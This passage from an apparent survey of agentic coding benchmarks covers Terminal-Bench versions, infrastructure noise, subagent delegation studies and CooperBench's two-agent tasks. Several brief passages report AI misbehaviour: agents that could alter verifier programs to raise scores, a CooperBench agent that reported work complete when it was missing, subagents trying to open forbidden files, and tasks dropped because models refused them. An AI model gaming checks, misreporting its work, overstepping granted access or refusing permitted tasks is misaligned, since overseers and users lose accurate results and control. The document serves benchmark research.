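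Outside changes can still affect results because builds download packages and base images from public registries. Ding and colleagues specify the version of each base image but not its exact contents, so a publisher could replace an image without changing its version label. They rerun the reference solutions before an evaluation to detect such changes. Timing can also matter. Two of their checks on the tasks failed when the computer was short of memory and passed when it was idle.

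Replay also cannot test some kinds of work, because the verifier deletes the live system and with it the evidence of whether the agent interrupted service during a repair or left unwanted files and processes behind. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead inspects the system that the agent leaves, in some cases after restarting it. Its 12 tasks use containers, virtual machines and physical servers. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, 91.5 percent of the checks on basic function passed, compared with 80.9 percent on durability and 38.9 percent on cleanup. Differences between tasks may account for part of the decline, because not every task includes all three types of check.

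Gao and colleagues plan to add tasks on Amazon's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes services, but have not yet run any. They intend to keep the software versions, network settings and permissions constant for each task, but Amazon or Microsoft would still operate part of the system, so the benchmark could not control everything.

*MLOps-Bench* (2026) covers some CI work for machine-learning projects, including tasks in which a failed data check must show up in CI. Hidden tests grade the agent's changes. These tests can show that the project's CI code works correctly, but they alone do not require the agent to wait for a hosted service, read its report and respond.

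## Terminal-Bench: grading what a command-line session leaves behind

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line, a goal and a time limit, then grades the files or system the agent leaves behind. Some of its tasks resemble the setup and deployment work described above, while others have little to do with software development. Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a research nonprofit, led the first release in May 2025. Five more versions had come out by November 2026, most of which fixed faults that had made agents look less capable than they were.

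### One task taken apart

Epoch AI reproduces a task from the first version that involves Raman spectroscopy, a way of identifying a material from the light it scatters. The agent has to fit curves to two peaks in a set of measurements. It then writes four numbers for each peak to a file in JSON, a text format for structured data. Like every Terminal-Bench task, this one has five parts:

| Part | Contents | Purpose |
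|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal and the exact format of the output | Defines the result, but leaves the method open |
| Container | The measurements and some installed software | Gives every agent the same starting point |
| Time limit | The longest a run may last | Ends runs that would never finish |
| Reference solution | A script that a person has checked | Shows that the task is possible |
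| Verifier | A set of test cases | Decides whether the output is right |

The agent has to work out on its own how the data file is organised, install a curve-fitting package if it uses one, run the fit, judge whether the curves make sense and save the numbers. It fails if it prints the right numbers but never writes the file, or if it writes the file, then notices that the fit was poor and never updates it.

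### Many routes to one result

Final-state scoring suits this kind of work because each task can be done in many ways. One agent might use a Python library for the Raman task and another might write its own fitting program. As in other coding benchmarks, the verifier checks only the result.

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents' methods differ from people's. The benchmark turns recordings of developers' terminal sessions into tasks. In one, the agent has to recover login details from a file of captured network traffic. The person in the recording replayed the traffic with the program ettercap, while agents read the file directly with tshark and some Python. The verifier accepts both solutions, although they have no commands in common.

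For each solved task, Chu and colleagues compared the set of commands the agent used, A, with the set in the human solution, B:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the agent used five commands and the person used four, with two in common, the overlap would be two of seven distinct commands, or about 29 percent. The median across solved tasks was 21.4 percent. The methods were probably more alike than this suggests, because Chu and colleagues removed failed attempts and redundant commands from the human recordings but not from the agents' runs.

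An agent gets full credit for a correct final file even if its method was clumsy, for example if it reinstalled the same package four times before reading the error message.

### Tasks that stop working

A task can become unfair after its authors finish it. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes a task in version 1.0 that required agents to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. In November 2025, version 2.0 replaced the old tasks with 89 that people and language models had checked more thoroughly. Every agent tested in *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) scored below 65 percent on these tasks.

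Even after this checking, 28 of the 89 tasks needed repairs, which arrived with version 2.1 in May 2026. Terminal-Bench (2026) sorts the faults into three categories:

- In nine tasks, something outside the container had changed. The containers themselves were fixed, but agents could download packages or data from the internet.
- Eight tasks allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably.
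- In the rest, the instructions did not match the tests. One task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, while its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

As with the flawed tasks in SWE-bench, the score alone could make these faults look like orchestration failures.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means they are identical. On the repaired tasks, 28.8 percent of the tokens (units of text) spent on what version 2.0 counted as failures went into work that version 2.1 showed to be solvable.

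Even with a high correlation, scores and rankings can change enough to matter to someone choosing between two systems. In the 14 results that Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares, the top two changed places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose from seventh to fourth, and its score rose from 58.0 to 70.1 percent, though neither the model nor the harness was new.

### Telling an agent's failure from the machine's

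The eight tasks with tight budgets suggest that, more generally, a run can succeed on one machine and fail on a smaller one. Anthropic measured this effect on version 2.0 by running the same Claude model on the same tasks and changing only the memory, the processor power and how strictly the system enforced the limits. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) describes six such configurations on Google's Kubernetes service. Scores under the most and least generous configurations differed by 6 percentage points, according to *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. If resources made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

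A system that runs containers can guarantee each one a certain amount of memory and shut it down if it exceeds a set limit. If the guarantee and the limit both equal the task's stated requirement, installing a large package can end the run, because it may briefly take more memory than the rest of the task.

Anthropic counted infrastructure errors as well as scores to separate these failures from the agent's own. Raising the resource ceiling to three times the stated requirement cut the error rate from 5.8 to 2.1 percent. The score rose too little to rule out chance (p = 0.40), perhaps because many of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With even more resources, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

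To see why these two effects differ, suppose an agent has to summarise a large data file. It can read the file line by line, which takes little memory, or load it all at once. If it reads line by line, a little headroom keeps a brief memory spike during installation from crashing the run. Unlimited memory also lets an agent that loads the whole file succeed, which makes the task easier. Anthropic therefore recommends a ceiling high enough to prevent most crashes but low enough that any change in the score stays within the noise. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, the company evaluated that model with the stated resources guaranteed and a ceiling of three times that amount.

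This method works for averages but cannot show whether the agent or the machine caused a particular run to fail. If an agent runs out of memory because it started too many builds at once, the mistake is the agent's, but the log may look the same as if the machine had too little memory. Someone would have to read the trajectory to tell the difference.

Some infrastructure errors are easier to classify because they happen before the agent does anything. Chu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in the OpenHands harness on 200 tasks and found a pass rate of 45.0 percent. The rate rose to 57.3 percent when they excluded tasks where the evaluation software failed before the agent acted, for instance because a container took too long to start. The higher figure is a better estimate of what the agent can do if the excluded tasks were about as hard as the others.

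Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability* advises scepticism about score differences below 3 points unless the testers publish their machine settings.

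### Version 3.0: harder tasks and a separate container for grading

By mid-2026, leading models had similar scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Claude Fable 5 at 83.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9 percent. Version 3.0, released in July, has 74 new tasks in seven domains. On these tasks, the same two models scored 33.8 and 21.1 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 34.4 percent.

Some tasks look hard only because they are broken, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found. When the Terminal-Bench team searched more than 30 benchmarks for difficult tasks, it rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In its copy of one Gaia2 task, for example, the events the agent was supposed to react to never occurred, so every run timed out.

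In version 3.0, each new task therefore goes through several trial runs. The reference solution has to pass, a capable agent attempts the task normally, and another agent tries to cheat. Subject experts also check that the instructions match the verifier.

The other main change was to grade the agent's output in a separate container. At the end of a run, the harness copies the output from the agent's container, stores it, and loads it into the container where the verifier runs. The output can be source code, a compiled program, a mathematical proof, a database snapshot or the disk image of a whole virtual machine. As in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the separation means that agents can no longer raise their scores by altering programs that the verifier uses. They do have open internet access, but are instructed not to look for solutions.

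A database snapshot, like the replay in FDE-Bench, would not show whether the agent interrupted service while moving the data. To grade interruptions, the task has to record them during the run.

### Version 4.0: time limits and what a version number means

Time limits can distort scores much as memory limits do. Buchanan and colleagues found that changing the harness on version 2.1 lowered OpenAI models' accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The slower runs had run out of time, and a larger time budget for each task closed the gap.

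Version 4.0 followed in August 2026 with an eight-hour limit for every task. The Terminal-Bench team set the memory and processor limits using Anthropic's approach of running the tasks with plenty of headroom and then choosing a level that did not affect the scores. The team reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or replies that exceed the maximum length.

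The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, which left 66. Of the eight, two had become too easy, two led models to refuse, two had publicly available solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. A task counts as too easy once every size of model in the latest generation solves it in all five attempts.

A generous time limit prevents slow machines from causing failures, but it also lets an agent spend hours on the wrong approach and still pass. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the cost of each evaluation, which gives some idea of how much work agents waste. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 58.2 percent, at costs of about $600 and $3,300. They used the same number of tokens, so the difference in cost comes from prices. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, more than any other model on the leaderboard, and scored 12.4 percent.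 Even with an eight-hour limit, it sometimes ran out of time.

With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench also adopted a rule for numbering. Each version has three numbers, and the one that changes determines what happens to old results:

| Change | What is different | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First number, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | The tasks, instructions, tools or resources that the agent works with | Rerun the agent |
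| Second number, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The verifier | Regrade the stored output |
| Third number, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, or a repair to an unreliable reference solution | Reuse the scores |

The distinction depends on whether the change could have affected what the agent did. If the old test required a particular function name and the new one does not, the agent's old code is still valid evidence and is easy to regrade. If the agent gets twice as much memory, it might have worked differently, so the task has to be run again. By this rule, version 2.1 should have had a new major version number, because it changed the resources for several tasks.

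Models that took both versions 3.0 and 4.0 in the same harness show why old scores can't carry over:

| Model | Harness | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 14.6% | 12.4% |

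Most changes are within the margin of error, which is between 3 and 4 points for these models on version 4.0. The exception is Claude Fable 5, which was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.0 and led it by 7 points on version 4.0. The extra time, the repaired tasks, the removal of tasks that models refused, and different reasoning effort settings could each have contributed. Someone who compared the 44.5 percent with another model's score on version 3.0 would mistake the effect of these changes for a difference in ability.

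### The latest version and its leaders

In late November 2026, Terminal-Bench's official instructions named version 4.1.0. It has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated verifiers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which is a reason to regrade. Snorkel AI's list for version 4.1 puts an entry called Copilot Fusion first with 71.2 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 65.8 percent each. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 64.8 percent on version 4.0. With five attempts at each task, its one-point rise amounts to about three of 330 runs.

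Other testers get different results. Artificial Analysis ran version 4.0 itself, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67.2 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1 percent. Snorkel AI lists the same Kimi model at 60.9 percent on the same version. The two Kimi scores differ by 6.3 points, more than the gap between first and second place on version 4.1. The harness, the machines, the model's settings or chance could explain the difference.

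The increase since July is still too large for such differences to explain. The best score was about 34 percent on version 3.0 at its release, and the same models reached at most 44.5 percent on version 4.0. Newer models have added at least 20 points to that in a few months.

### TerminalWorld's objection

Chu and colleagues argue that Terminal-Bench measures the wrong kind of terminal work because experts who write benchmark tasks tend to produce puzzles that are difficult for agents but unlike what developers do every day. Their own benchmark, TerminalWorld, published in May 2026, takes its tasks from terminal sessions that developers recorded and shared on the site asciinema.

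Filtering reduced 80,870 recordings to 9,492. A language model inferred the goal of each session and extracted a clean script from it. An agent then tried to build a container in which the script would run, and succeeded for 5,035 recordings. Finally, the agent wrote tests, which had to pass after the full script ran and fail when nothing was run or the script was incomplete. This left 1,530 tasks, and people reviewed 200 of them by hand for use in the main experiments.

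The solutions to TerminalWorld's tasks use 1,280 different commands, 91 percent of which never appear in the solutions to the 241 tasks of Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0. Part of that difference is due to size, since TerminalWorld has six times as many tasks. But it also has a larger proportion of tasks on CI, cloud infrastructure and groups of containers, where coordination matters most.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of eight models, at 62.5 percent. Agents did well at setting up environments (87.5 percent on average) and at building and testing software (78.1 percent), but poorly at debugging (39.3 percent) and at making programs faster (28.1 percent). The setup score is much higher than the early results on EnvBench. Newer models account for some of the difference, but the tasks may also be easier, because Chu and colleagues discarded every session that their own agent could not reproduce.

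Failed attempts used 3.3 times as many tokens as successful ones on average. In one, the agent spent 56 turns assembling a DjVu document byte by byte, although the container already had two programs for creating one. Chu and colleagues report that in 55.3 percent of failed runs the agent never used a specialised tool from the human solution. This is weak evidence that not using the tool caused the failure, because successful agents also used few of the same commands as people.

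The TerminalWorld paper's main argument against Terminal-Bench is that its scores hardly predict scores on TerminalWorld. Across the eight models, the correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-5.5, for example, scored about 83 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but 53.5 percent on TerminalWorld, behind several models it had beaten on Terminal-Bench.

Eight models are too few to support a firm conclusion. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.20 with that sample size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The comparison also uses published Terminal-Bench scores, which companies may have obtained with their own harnesses, whereas every model ran in the same harness on TerminalWorld. Most of the models scored between 49 and 58 percent on TerminalWorld, a range so narrow that chance could reorder them.

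TerminalWorld is not a representative sample of everyday work either. Chu and colleagues note that most of the recordings are planned demonstrations rather than real debugging sessions. They also excluded sessions that used text editors such as vim, and favoured longer and more specialised sessions when choosing the 200 tasks. Both benchmarks therefore leave out much of a developer's ordinary day, which includes a lot of editing, false starts and short commands.

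Terminal-Bench has since expanded, mostly into areas outside everyday command-line work. Shaw (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, lists tasks whose names suggest insurance claims, flight scheduling, mechanical design and musical harmony. A separate set, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 tasks from scientific research. These additions make the benchmark more representative of the work people might give to an agent with a computer, as the Terminal-Bench team wanted. They do not resolve the complaint about everyday terminal sessions, because few developers use the terminal for problems like musical harmony.

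The expansion also makes the total score harder to read as a measure of coordination. An agent may fail a harmony task because it knows too little about music, even if it runs every program in the right order. Other tasks on Shaw's list, such as `live-database-cutover` and `payments-pipeline-fix`, sound much closer to the work in DevOps-Gym and FDE-Bench. Someone choosing an agent to maintain software would learn more from its results on those tasks than from its average over all 66.

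## Handing work to subagents

In most of the runs described so far, one agent did all the work. Many harnesses also let a main agent start subagents, each of which takes on part of the task. One subagent might search a large repository while another writes tests, and the main agent then has to combine their results. Most benchmarks score only the combined result. ClawArena-Team, MS-Eval and DecisionBench, all published in 2026, also score how the main agent delegates, although none of them focuses on software.

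### From instructions to result

Harnesses usually offer delegation as a set of tools. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, the model in Codex can start a subagent, send it more input, wait for it, resume it and close it. OpenCode offers fixed roles, such as planning or exploring, and its harness limits the tools for each role. Delegating involves several choices, and each can go wrong:

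| Step | What the main agent decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Which part to hand over | The part is too small to be worth it, or depends on unfinished work |
| Model | Which model does the work | The model is too weak, or cannot read the material |
| Access | Which tools and folders the subagent gets | It cannot finish, or it can change files it should leave alone |
| Instructions | What to tell the subagent | A fact that the main agent knows is missing |
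| Wait | How long to wait, and what to do meanwhile | Time runs out before the results arrive |
| Result | Whether to trust the report, and how to use it | A wrong report spreads, or the parts do not fit together |

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a delegation tool with optional settings for the subagent's model and reasoning effort. The tool's instructions advise the main agent to delegate work that can run alongside its own and to keep any step it must finish before continuing.

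Limiting a subagent's tools can prevent accidents. Anthropic gives the example of a subagent that reviews documentation with tools for reading and searching but not editing. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose subagents originally had the same tools as the main agent. Now only the main agent can edit the task list, because several agents changing it at once could leave it inconsistent.

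The instructions matter because a subagent usually starts without the main agent's conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the subagent works through logs and files in its own context and returns only a summary. This keeps the main agent's context short, but a fact left out of the instructions or the summary is not passed on. Suppose the main agent in the C example knows that the package needs rebuilding after each edit but delegates the fix without saying so. The subagent may correct the C code, test the old binary and report that the correction failed, and the main agent will see only that report.

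*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed because the main agent waited too long for its subagents. Kimi Code, a coding agent from the company Moonshot, had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 of the program's commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had up to two hours. Two of them finished before the deadline. The main agent never got to combine or test the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

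### ClawArena-Team: scoring the manager

*CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model manages subagents. Its 41 invented workplace scenarios, from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, contain 258 rounds. Each round has a user request and a command that checks the resulting files. Before 44 of the rounds, new or corrected files arrive that change the right answer.

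The main agent has to delegate because it can read only text and open only some of the folders. To create a subagent, it writes a prompt and chooses the model, tools and folders. It can also write a short program, called a workflow, that runs several subagents in parallel or passes work from one stage to the next. Every main agent chooses from the same small set of subagent models, so a better score cannot come from having better subagent models available.

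The overall score is

score = C × (T + R + W + M) / 4

- C is the share of rounds that pass.
- T is the share of granted types of tool that subagents use.
- R is the share of subagents that comply with a read-only rule. A subagent breaks it if its job is only to read but it has a tool that can change files.
- W is the share of granted files that subagents open.
- M is the share of subagents whose model suits the material, such as a vision model that actually reads images.

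Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. It passed 74.4 percent of rounds, and its four management measures were 76.4, 98.8, 49.2 and 97.9 percent:

0.744 × (0.764 + 0.988 + 0.492 + 0.979) / 4 ≈ 0.60

Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 92 percent on both R and M, but none reached 50 percent on W. Main agents typically granted access to more than twice as many files as the subagents opened. Xiong and colleagues conclude that granting access is the main weakness. Unneeded access increases the damage a faulty subagent could do, but some of it is hard to avoid. A subagent looking for the source of a bug may need access to a whole folder even if it ends up opening only three files, because nobody knows beforehand which three it will need.

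The four management measures have little influence on the ranking. The average of these measures is between 76 and 81 percent for each of the 11 stronger models, so most of the difference in scores comes from C. The largest exception is GPT-5.5, which ranked sixth by rounds passed but third overall.

The overall score can also hide large differences in behaviour. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar results on W, but GPT-5.5's subagents tried to open forbidden files an average of 0.48 times each, compared with 5.78 times for DeepSeek's. Perhaps DeepSeek told its subagents to use files it had not given them access to, or the subagents strayed from their tasks. Neither the overall score nor W shows which explanation is correct.

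Some failures resemble those caused by stale state in coding tasks. In a product launch scenario, a main agent acknowledged a correction in conversation but never updated the document it had already written. Models almost never passed every round of a scenario, because later rounds often depend on earlier ones.

### MS-Eval: when to delegate

ClawArena-Team makes delegation necessary, so it cannot test whether a main agent delegates too often. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this with 166 tasks that involve many external tools, such as course-management systems, online shops and spreadsheets. They judged that subagents would help in 89 tasks and that the main agent should do the other 77 alone.

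Each of the 89 tasks has an ideal plan. One task is to survey five research papers and produce a spreadsheet and a presentation. In its plan, two subagents first study the instructions and find candidate papers. Five more read one paper each, then one subagent writes the spreadsheet while another writes the presentation.

The scoring has three parts. The first measures how often the main agent delegates in the 77 tasks that don't need it and how often it fails to in the 89 that do. The second measures how well the subagents' jobs match the plan, combining precision and recall into F1, as EnConda-Bench does for errors. The third compares success, steps and cost with those of the same model working alone. When subagents run in parallel, only the slowest one's steps count.

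For each of these three comparisons, a utility U shows whether delegation helped:

U = with subagents / (with subagents + alone) for success

U = alone / (with subagents + alone) for steps and cost

A value of 50 percent means no difference, and higher is better. The final index is F1 multiplied by the average of the three utilities. GLM-5.3, for example, had an F1 of 51.1 percent and an average utility of 48.0 percent, which gives an index of about 25 percent. The results for five of the eight models were:

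| Model | Failed to delegate when useful | Delegated unnecessarily | F1 | Index | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | 24.6% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | 22.7% | +10.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | 17.9% | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | 15.6% | −21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | −4.2 |

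GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in almost every task and did much worse than when it worked alone. It failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, and Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of these failures to errors that spread from subagents. In one of these, a subagent analysed the data in a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. Other subagents built a spreadsheet and documents from that summary without checking the source.

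Delegation can also waste effort even when the result is correct. In a task about course enrolment, GPT-5.6 Sol ran four subagents one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 when it worked alone. GLM-5.3 ran its subagents in parallel on the same task and took 23 steps, compared with 36 alone.

Not all of the gains came from subagents, however. In 559 of the 1,328 comparisons across the eight models, the main agent could delegate but did not. The new setup did better in 305 of these and worse in 254. Ding and colleagues suggest that the instructions about delegation sometimes led to better solutions, but chance differences between runs could also explain much of this. For Kimi K3, 89 of the 130 comparisons that favoured the new setup involved no subagent.

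The index also rewards agreement with a plan that may not be best. Kimi K3 was the only model with all three utilities above 50 percent, yet it ranked fourth because it delegated less than the plans recommend. Ding and colleagues tested the plans by giving them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its F1 rose to 92.5 percent and it took about 13 percent fewer steps than when working alone, but its success rate hardly changed. It also spent about 3.2 times as much money as it did alone, a cost utility of 23.6 percent. The plans therefore seem to save time, but not to save money or solve more tasks.

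### DecisionBench: choosing which model to ask

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of model. It uses tasks from GAIA, τ-bench and the multi-turn part of BFCL, and lets each of 11 models ask the other ten for help. The helper sees only the request the main agent writes, not the earlier conversation.

They first ran the models on a fifth of the tasks to measure how good each was at seven skills, such as finding information or calculating. On the remaining tasks, they varied what the main agent could learn about the other models. In some runs it had only their names. In others, its prompt also included one of three kinds of description, or it had a tool for looking up their past results. For each request, a program identified the main skill needed and checked whether the agent had chosen the model with the best earlier pass rate on that skill.

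| Information about the other models | Chose the best-suited model | Requests counted | GAIA | τ-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 | 40.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Descriptions from public sources | 7.5% | 227 | 39.5% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Past results in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 | 40.3% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Descriptions by two other models | 15.5% | 233 | 39.3% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
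| Past results on request | 29.5% | 122 | 40.8% | 69.4% | 53.9% |

The differences in average quality are small enough to be chance. Gao and colleagues correctly argue that a benchmark with only a final score would miss the improvement in choosing models, but that improvement is less impressive than the percentages suggest. With only names, agents chose the best-suited of ten models in about 48 of 339 requests (14 percent), compared with about 10 percent for a random choice. When they could look up past results, they chose it in about 36 of 122 (30 percent). The rate doubled because agents made far fewer requests to the other models, although they also made fewer to the best-suited one.

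Agents also asked for help so rarely that better choices could not have changed the averages much. They made at most 0.41 requests per task on GAIA and almost none on τ-bench.

The label "best-suited" is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.7's profile lists an 82 percent pass rate for following company policy, but this is based on only 11 tasks, of which it passed 9. By a standard calculation, its true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 95 percent.

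### The ceiling for perfect delegation

Gao and colleagues also estimate how much better the agents could do if they delegated perfectly. For each task from the names-only condition, they:

1. Identify the main skill the task required.
2. Find the model with the best earlier pass rate on that skill.
3. Suppose that this model did the whole task and succeeded at that rate.
4. Average the results and compare them with the actual scores.

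The estimated ceiling is 67.5 percent on GAIA, 84.8 percent on τ-bench and 84.9 percent on BFCL, 15 to 31 points above the actual averages. The calculation assumes that the program identified the right skill, that the new tasks are as hard as the earlier ones, that the helper has all the information it needs, and that delegating adds no overhead. If helpers achieved only 70 percent of their earlier pass rates, the gap would shrink to between 6 and 19 points.

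Choosing the highest of several uncertain pass rates also tends to favor a model that got lucky, which makes the ceiling too high. But an agent that gave each step of a task to a different model might exceed that ceiling.

A larger problem is that the calculation replaces the main agent instead of measuring how well it could coordinate. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 17 percent of the GAIA tasks, and its estimated ceiling is 80 percent. Most of that gain would come from having a stronger model do the whole task, and a user could get the same benefit by choosing the stronger model at the start.

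### How far the results apply to software

DecisionBench has no coding tasks in its main results. Gao and colleagues left out SWE-Bench Pro because its containers did not run reliably in their setup. ClawArena-Team includes some work with code, such as reviewing a migration, but its scores combine all types of tasks.

Coding agents, by contrast, often use the same model for every subagent. These subagents can help by working in parallel or checking each other, although DecisionBench's method would predict almost no gain from delegating to them. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared Codex with and without subagents on tasks that involve building a whole program. On atlas, a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the hidden tests alone and 77 percent with subagents that used the same model.

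Most of that gain seems to have come from more checking. The agent had a working copy of the original program, and its score without subagents rose to 75 percent when it was prompted to examine that copy thoroughly first. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88 percent without subagents, and adding them raised its score by only two points. On randomly chosen tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that subagents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

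Delegation is therefore costly in software too, as it was in MS-Eval, and its effect on success is also mixed. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents on 354 tasks with and without subagents. On a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Codex resolved 71 percent either way, while with subagents Claude Code fell from 83 to 59 percent and Kimi Code from 77 to 59 percent. These repairs are usually small, so there is little work to divide. On 26 tasks that required writing a whole Python library, subagents raised Codex from 35 to 58 percent and Claude Code from 58 to 65 percent, but lowered Kimi Code from 58 to 46 percent. Each agent had the same time budget in both conditions, so time spent coordinating subagents left less for the task.

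*Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives an example of this trade-off in a task about running AI models more efficiently. One main agent used about 28 percent of its tool calls to coordinate subagents and completed 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The prompt required at least five subagent tasks, so the agent could not decide against delegating.

Results about dividing the work are harder to transfer. MS-Eval's plans use an average of 8.6 subagents for tasks that only require reading and 2.3 for tasks that only require writing. Several agents can read different papers without affecting one another, but two agents editing different source files can break the program if one changes a function that the other's code calls. Li and colleagues labelled the failures in their recorded runs, and problems with shared files and merging were one of four main categories. MS-Eval's survey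 task largely avoids such problems by telling the agents that only one of them may write each file.

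## Working with other agents and colleagues

A subagent takes its instructions from the main agent that started it. Developers more often work alongside people who have their own assignments, know different facts and can refuse to approve a change. Several benchmarks from 2026 test coding agents in this situation, using either other agents or simulated colleagues.

### CooperBench: two features in one codebase

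*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two agents different features to add to the same project. Each agent works in its own container and sees only its own assignment. The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can open the other's files. The verifier then merges the two patches and runs the tests for both features, all of which must pass.

In one task, two agents add features to a program that saves images. One must keep images editable after saving, and the other must back up any file about to be overwritten. Both features change the same function. The first agent's code is meant to run at the end of that function, so the second agent must not make the function return early.

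To create such tasks, Khatua and colleagues wrote pools of two to twelve features that affect overlapping code, each pool for a fixed version of a project. Any two features in a pool make a task, so a pool of n features gives n(n − 1)/2 tasks. For example, the six features for DSPy, a library for programming with language models, give 15. The 34 pools give 652 tasks. For each pool, the researchers also wrote a single patch that adds every feature and passes every test, which shows that the features are compatible. However, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77.3 percent of tasks.

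Khatua and colleagues compared each pair with a single agent that had to add both features:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

For the three strongest models, splitting the work lowered the success rate by 20 to 22 percentage points, a relative drop of 42 to 61 percent from the single agent's rate. These are 2025 models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

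In a small experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. If features succeed independently, 68.6 percent for two implies about 83 percent for each, and therefore 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were well below these estimates.

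The agents used as much as 20 percent of their steps on messages, which reduced the number of merge conflicts. But when Khatua and colleagues removed the messaging tool, success rates did not change significantly. The agents had learned to avoid editing the same lines, but two patches can merge cleanly and still not work together. The most common problems in failed runs were that both agents had written the same functionality (33 percent) and that they had chosen incompatible designs (30 percent).

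Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes:

- In 42 percent, an agent knew its partner's plan but did not take it into account. One agent announced that it would call a function its partner was adding, then wrote its code as if that function would not exist.
- In 32 percent, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged code.
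- In 26 percent, communication failed. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

Successful pairs of agents tended to make precise agreements. In one pair, an agent said it would edit lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner replied that it would insert its code after line 84.

Broken promises probably did more harm because the two agents worked in isolated containers. Developers can usually download a colleague's unfinished branch and test it with their own, but CooperBench's agents could not, so they had no direct way to check whether a report was false. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange function signatures and check that their work fits together before declaring it safe to merge. They leave testing different communication tools to other researchers.

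### SWE-Team-Bench: divided evidence and permissions

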